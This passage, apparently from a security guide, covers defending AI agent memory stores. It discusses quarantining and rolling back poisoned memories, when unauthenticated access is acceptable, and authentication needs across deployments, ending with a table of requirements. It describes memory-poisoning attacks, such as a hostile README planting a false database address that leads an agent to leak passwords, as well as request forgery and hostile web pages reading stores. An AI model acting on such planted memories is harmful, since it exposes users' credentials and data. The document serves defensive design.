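Quarantine takes a suspicious entry out of recall without deleting it. This preserves the evidence, and the entry is easy to restore if the report was wrong, as some will be. On a shared service, an attacker could also report legitimate entries to remove them. In PerMIT's shared tier, a rejection only flags an entry and stops it from gaining community approval. Up to 31 later users then vote, and the entry leaves the shared tier only if 12 reject it. Until then, people can still use it if they approve it themselves.

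Removing the right entries usually corrects the answers they corrupted. When Gao and colleagues withheld the poisoned records from recall, between 89% and 96% of the corrupted answers became correct. However, they already knew which records to withhold, and for attacks split into several pieces, they had to withhold all the pieces together.

In a real store, the false entry may have produced others. Suppose the agent used the false database address for two weeks. During that time it wrote a summary of the test setup and saved a skill for running the tests, and the service merged the address into a genuine note about the test script. A thorough rollback would go roughly like this:

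1. Quarantine the false entry, and block the document it came from so that the agent doesn't save it again.
2. Follow the provenance records to everything derived from it, including the summary, the skill and the merged note.
3. Rebuild each of these from its remaining sources. The merged note still contains a useful fact about the script, so deleting it would lose good information.
4. Update the search index, caches and shared copies, and make sure a later restore from backup doesn't bring the entry back.
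5. Use the log to find every session that recalled the false entry or anything derived from it, and check what the agents did.

The team's last step, which is easy to forget, is to change any password the agent has already sent to the attacker's database, because rolling back the memory won't retrieve it.

Provenance is hard to trace because a language model's output doesn't show which parts of the prompt influenced a sentence. It is safest to assume that anything written in a session may derive from any memory in that session's prompt. If the false line was in a file that loads in every session, every memory saved since the line was added is suspect. The team could first search for the false address, then review the remaining entries that affect what agents do.

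Restoring a snapshot from before the attack is much simpler. It removes everything the false entry produced, but it also removes every legitimate memory saved since the snapshot. That loss is often acceptable for one developer but rarely for a service with many customers.

### Microsoft 365 and the proposal for verifiable governance

Besides checking explicit memory writes, Microsoft 365 Copilot lets users view and delete saved memories and lets administrators turn the feature off. These controls are practical and an ordinary office worker can understand them, but they depend on someone noticing a bad memory. Deleting that memory from the list also doesn't show whether anything derived from it remains.

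Lin and colleagues' proposal for verifiable governance is more ambitious than Microsoft's controls. To verify the accountability they call for, an organisation would need evidence of each step in a memory's life, such as a record of an entry's sources and proof that a deletion reached every copy. Such evidence would help a hospital or bank answer an auditor's questions. However, the proposal is a goal for designers, while Microsoft's controls are in a product people already use.

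### Which defences suit which store

Someone with a local store can get a lot of protection with little effort and no extra model calls. If the memories are text files, version control keeps a history of changes and makes rollback simple. The user can keep their own instructions in one file and the agent's notes in another, record a source next to each note, and skim the changes after a session. The agent should also ask before it makes a payment or sends data to a new address.

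Signatures help much less on a laptop, because malware in the user's account can usually read the key. SMSR is a poor fit for a small personal store because its guarantee needs at least 20 relevant entries and every question takes ten times as much compute. TMA-NM's check takes little compute, and PerMIT lets a single user act as the approver, but both need changes to the agent itself, so they will be realistic for most individuals only if agent developers build them in.

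A shared service has more reason to adopt the remaining measures. It can keep its signing key on a separate system, set quotas for each user, and have staff review quarantined entries. It also needs detailed provenance and selective rollback. SMSR might be worth the overhead for a few high-stakes questions about facts that appear in many entries. For payments and other consequential actions, the rule about the lowest trust level is a better starting point, since it works even when nobody has recognised the memory as false.

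## When unauthenticated access is acceptable

An agent's memory store often doesn't need a password when it is a text file on a developer's laptop and the developer skims the changes after each session.

A memory store doesn't need authentication if another mechanism ensures that everyone who can reach it is allowed to perform every operation on every record. The service would accept all their requests anyway, so identifying the sender wouldn't change the outcome. Authentication becomes necessary if even one person who can reach the store has fewer permissions. For example, if an intern may read a team's store but not empty it, the service has to distinguish the intern's requests from everyone else's.

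The test applies to programs as well as people. The developer may do anything with their own memories, but they never agreed to let a package's installation script read them, even though the script runs under their account. Applied strictly, the test would rule out unauthenticated access on almost every ordinary laptop, so the last condition below is a judgement about how much harm the owner can accept.

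The author of the hostile README doesn't affect the answer, because their text arrives through a caller who is entitled to write.

### Five conditions

An owner can check each of these:

1. Everyone who can reach the store has the same rights to all of it. Take the most private memory and the most destructive operation, and ask whether each of those people may read the one and perform the other.
2. The operating system or a network boundary limits who can reach the store, and someone has tested that it does. Try to open the file or connect to the service from a second user account and from a second machine.
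3. No web page can send requests that the service accepts. A stdio service meets this condition automatically. An HTTP service should refuse a test request that has a stranger's domain in its Host header, and another that has one in its Origin header.
4. Nobody needs to know who wrote each entry.
5. The owner can accept the loss if a compromised program reads, changes or deletes everything. Imagine the whole store published, and then imagine it gone. A backup helps only with the second.

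The fourth condition can fail even when only one person uses the store. If an editor, a terminal agent and an email agent all save memories, the developer may want to know which of them saved a false address. Each program can include its name with every entry. This is enough to trace accidental errors, but a compromised program can give another program's name.

If the fifth condition fails, for example because the store contains customer records, adding a token may not be enough. Malware in the owner's account could probably read the token too, so the owner should move the store to a separate account or machine and require a credential there.

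### Stores on a single machine

A stdio subprocess needs no credentials because only the program that launched it can send it requests, and file permissions keep other accounts away from its data. Pipekit's *Security & Transports* reaches the same conclusion for an MCP server that isn't a memory store, on the grounds that there is no network surface to defend. But some stdio programs only forward requests to a memory service elsewhere, and that service needs its own authentication.

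The Coalition for Secure AI recommends stdio for local use but cautions that stdio's lack of isolation may make it insufficient for production systems that handle sensitive data or serve several users. A system that handles sensitive data would fail the fifth condition, and one that serves several users would fail the first.

A loopback service can go without credentials only if the machine has one user, the service rejects requests from web pages, and nothing forwards outside traffic to it. A shared machine requires credentials because other users' programs can also connect to the service. Even on a personal laptop, the owner can break these conditions without noticing, for example by moving the service into a container. A token is therefore the better default. Model Context Protocol's maintainers also suggest a Unix domain socket protected by file permissions, which gives a single user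 much the same protection without a token to manage.

Unauthenticated access is easiest to justify on an air-gapped machine with one user. There are no other users to distinguish, and a program that reads the memories has no network over which to send them. An HTTP service on this machine should still check the Origin header, because a manual may arrive as a web page containing a script that could try to add a false memory when the user opens it in a browser.

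### Stores on a shared network

Unauthenticated access isn't acceptable on a home network, even for someone who lives alone. Any guest with the Wi-Fi password can reach the memory store. So can the television and the doorbell, which run software the owner can't inspect and shouldn't be able to delete memories.

PMB's *Privacy and security*, written for a memory tool that a team can share, recommends putting a shared server behind a private network such as Tailscale or an SSH tunnel, and still requires a token. With an SSH tunnel, the memory service can stay on loopback, because SSH authenticates the user by key before forwarding anything. If the owner is the only person with an account on the server, the memory service is then about as exposed as a loopback service on a laptop.

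A container cluster is a group of machines that run many containers, usually under Kubernetes. In most clusters, it is a mistake to trust everything on the internal network, even though outsiders normally can't connect to it directly. Containers can generally connect to one another unless the operator adds rules, so an attacker who breaks into a forgotten test application can reach the memory store from there.

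An attacker may not have to break in if they can use server-side request forgery, which means getting a program to send requests to addresses the attacker can't reach directly. Model Context Protocol's maintainers describe how a malicious MCP server can do this to a client by giving an internal address as the place to look up login details. A program in the cluster that fetches links for users could be misused similarly. It would relay the attacker's requests as a browser can on a laptop, so the third condition has to cover such programs too.

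Redis has its background workers authenticate to the memory service even though both run in the same cluster. An operator could skip authentication for a store that only one agent can reach, after adding network rules and testing them from another container. But any mistake in those rules would expose the whole store, and if the agent serves many users, it has to keep their memories separate on its own.

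An air-gapped network with many users needs authentication. The laboratory's forty researchers don't all have the right to read each other's projects, so its network fails the first condition for unauthenticated access. Even if they did, the laboratory would need authentication to trace who imported a manual with the wrong calibration value.

The laboratory can't use a login provider on the internet, so it has to run one inside the air gap or issue credentials itself. Issuing a named token to each of forty people would be manageable. *MCP::Server::KnowledgeStore*, a shared store for agents on one network, uses named tokens instead of user accounts and records the token's name as the author of everything written with it. Each save adds a revision and keeps the earlier ones, so a researcher could read an entry as it was before someone changed it.

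### Open reads and protected writes

An owner might require credentials to write to a memory store but let anyone on the network read it. This is reasonable if the store holds only build commands and conventions that everyone in the office can already look up.

Few stores stay that harmless, because people tell an assistant all sorts of things and the software may save them automatically. Pluto Security lists credentials, private notes and meeting summaries among the typical contents. In mcp-memory-service, anonymous access was supposed to be read-only, but read access was enough for a hostile web page to copy the store.

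An attacker can also use information about the store itself. When anonymous access was on, the same service's detailed status page showed any caller its exact version, the operating system, the number of memories and the location of the database, which often includes the owner's username. The maintainer fixed this in version 10.21.0.

Open reads can also cost the owner money, since each search needs an embedding and an outside provider may charge to compute it. The Coalition for Secure AI calls running up these charges on purpose "denial of wallet". If the service extends an entry's life each time someone recalls it, an anonymous reader can also keep a false memory from expiring.

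The local memory server documented in *Security* lets a client without credentials request only answers that are safe for the public. The server withholds private memories whenever the audience is public or unknown. Full access requires an OAuth grant.

Allowing unauthenticated access to only the public notes in a mixed store depends on the server classifying every memory correctly, which is difficult when a language model wrote most of them. A separate store for public notes is easier to check, because the owner can read through it and decide whether they would let everyone in the office see each note.

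### Whether a personal store needs a key

Claude-mem's maintainers removed access tokens because they saw no real benefit for a single user. A good argument for this view is that the agent needs the token, so the token sits in a file that the user's programs can usually read. Malware can take the token from that file or copy the database without it.

A key can also cause problems. After a reinstallation, the agent may have the wrong key and carry on without its memories, and the developer may not know why it has forgotten the project's conventions. Developers also sometimes leave the key in configuration files that they commit to a repository.

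A key can also give operators false reassurance. *Exposed by Design* (2026), an assessment of internet-facing MCP servers, reports that the fixed tokens in its vulnerability filings were often predictable or empty. A server with such a token was no safer than one without authentication.

Other projects use tokens even on one machine. MemBerry's setup program generates a random API token and database passwords for containers that can all run on one laptop. MK-986123's *server-memory*, a local memory server, needs no port by default, but its optional loopback service requires a token unless the user turns authentication off. The Model Context Protocol's advice to authenticate connections makes no exception for local servers.

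A token limits the damage when a store becomes reachable by accident. The flaws that exposed local memory services to other users, web pages and the office network had different causes, but a required token would have kept the callers out in each case because they didn't have a secret.

Some programs on the same machine, such as a sandboxed application or a container that shares the host's network, can connect to a loopback port but cannot read the user's files. Code that an agent writes and runs in a sandbox may have the same access. In that case, requiring a token kept outside the sandbox prevents the code from changing the agent's memories.

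If each program has its own token, the log can also show which of them made a request.

The arguments for and against requiring a token conflict less than they seem to, because the argument against is mostly about malware and the argument for is mostly about accidents. The argument against is right for stdio, where a token would add almost nothing. The argument for is stronger for a loopback HTTP service, provided the software creates the token and gives it to the client automatically.

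People have more reason to allow anonymous access when authentication is hard to set up. NVD's *CVE-2026-33010 Detail*, a record in the US government's vulnerability database, describes anonymous access as a way to avoid OAuth in mcp-memory-service. OAuth requires a lot of setup for someone who wants to look at their own notes. The service also accepted a plain API key, and if it had generated one at installation, fewer people would have had a reason to turn on anonymous access.

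### Redis's defaults and some others

Redis has since changed its defaults, but its older product, Agent Memory Server, starts with authentication disabled, a mode that Redis' *Authentication* describes as suitable only for development. The server can require simple tokens or OAuth, but the store is open until the operator enables one of them.

The successor, Redis Agent Memory, requires agent keys if the self-hosted configuration doesn't name an authentication method or turn on another login system. An operator can disable authentication only by setting the method to "none" and the profile to exactly "dev". If the method is "none" with any other profile, the installer won't produce a configuration, and the service won't start with one the operator supplies. A mistake in the profile's name causes an error, which is easier to notice than an open store.

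Redis warns that in this mode any caller that can reach the service can read or write memories in every configured store. The software can't verify that a machine with the "dev" profile is a test machine, so an operator in a hurry could still put an open store into production. But they would have to change two settings, and a colleague reviewing the configuration would have a good chance of spotting them. Redis recommends naming agent keys explicitly for the same reason. The reviewer should also check the environment variables, because one of them overrides the authentication method in the file.

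In *Agent Memory Server (deprecated)*, Redis tells existing users to migrate because it no longer maintains the server. Its example switches a client from an unencrypted local address with no key to an encrypted address with an API key and a store ID. This change doesn't copy existing memories, so Redis suggests extracting them again or running both servers while the new store fills up. While both are running, the old server should require a token or stay unreachable from other machines.

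Several other products leave the decision to the operator. Couchbase's *Configure Agent Memory Authentication* lists authentication as off by default. The memory server in Synthetic Cognition Labs' *Production Deployment* has no built-in authentication, because teams use different login systems. The company says production teams must put an authenticating proxy in front of the server and keep the server on loopback. This can work well, but every program on the proxy's machine can still bypass the proxy.

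BoxLang's *Security and Access Control*, which covers MCP servers in general, calls open access suitable only for localhost deployments already protected by an address allowlist. The allowlist would help if the service accidentally became reachable from the network, but it doesn't distinguish between programs on the machine.

Pipekit's HTTP server listens on loopback and refuses any other address unless the user also passes an option that allows remote access. A memory service could go further by refusing to start on a network address without a credential, which would have protected the Nocturne Memory users who followed the Docker instructions without setting a token.

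Operators often leave remote MCP servers open. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found that 3,233 of 7,973 live servers, about 41%, exposed their tools without authentication. Some of these may be public on purpose, and the study wasn't limited to memory stores. *Exposed by Design* found that 380 of 414 audited servers lacked OAuth, but some of those required a key or token instead.

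### From the laptop to the hosted service

At first, a coding assistant's memory service runs as a subprocess on the developer's laptop and needs no credentials. Once the developer's editor and terminal agent share it over loopback, unauthenticated access is acceptable only if the service blocks requests from web pages. This is a good time to add a generated token, since there are only two clients to configure.

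The exemption ends when the service accepts connections from the office network, even if only one colleague plans to use it, because every machine on that network can then reach the port. It also ends while the developer has a public tunnel open to demonstrate the service, even if only for an afternoon.

The team now needs credentials for every caller, encryption, and a record of who wrote each entry. PMB's instructions for shared servers cover credentials, but they give every developer the same secret, so the token can't identify who wrote an entry. PMB's example also uses an unencrypted address, which is safe only if the private network or tunnel encrypts the traffic. Named tokens like KnowledgeStore's would suit the team better, with permissions that let the intern read but not delete.

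Before opening the store to others, the developer should review its contents. Memories that were harmless on a laptop may include passwords or remarks about colleagues. Old entries also lack a reliable record of who wrote them, so the team should mark them as unattributed rather than attribute them all to the laptop's owner.

Serving the first outside customer means putting the service on the internet, and that customer will want to control access through its own login system. With Zep's hosted *Memory MCP server*, the user signs in through the customer's identity provider, and Zep then issues a short-lived token to the client. Connections allow writes by default, but an administrator can make them read-only. A separate setting disables all writes for the account, which would be useful during a poisoning incident.

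Once several customers share the service, a valid login is no longer enough to determine which memories a caller may use. AWS lets operators of its hosted agent memory write rules that compare each request with the caller's token, such as a rule that gives callers access only to events recorded under their own ID. The team needs an equivalent rule that limits each customer to its own memories, and tests that try to bypass it.

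### Requirements by deployment

The table assumes that the store isn't limited to harmless public notes. Every deployment also needs checks on what the agent saves.

| Deployment | Credentials | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Stdio subprocess | None | File permissions that exclude other accounts, and a sandbox |
| Loopback service, one user | A generated token or a protected socket; none only if all five conditions hold | Host and Origin checks, and no forwarding from outside |
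| Loopback service, several users | A separate token for each user | Separate stores, plus Host and Origin checks |
| Home network | A token for each device, or an SSH tunnel to a loopback service | Encryption, plus Host and Origin checks |
| Office network | A login or named token for each person, and a separate identity for each background program | TLS, permissions, and a record of who wrote each entry |
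| Container cluster | A separate identity for each calling program | Network rules that admit only those programs, and encryption between machines |
| Single-tenant remote service | Login through the customer's identity provider, with short-lived tokens | TLS, permissions, rate limits, and a quick way to revoke access |
| Multi-tenant service | As for single-tenant, with the customer and user taken from the verified token | Enforced isolation between customers and users, with regular tests |
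| Air-gapped machine, one user | None | Disk encryption, controlled imports, and an Origin check if the service uses HTTP |
| Air-gapped network, many users | Named tokens, or a login provider inside the gap | As for an office network, plus controlled imports |
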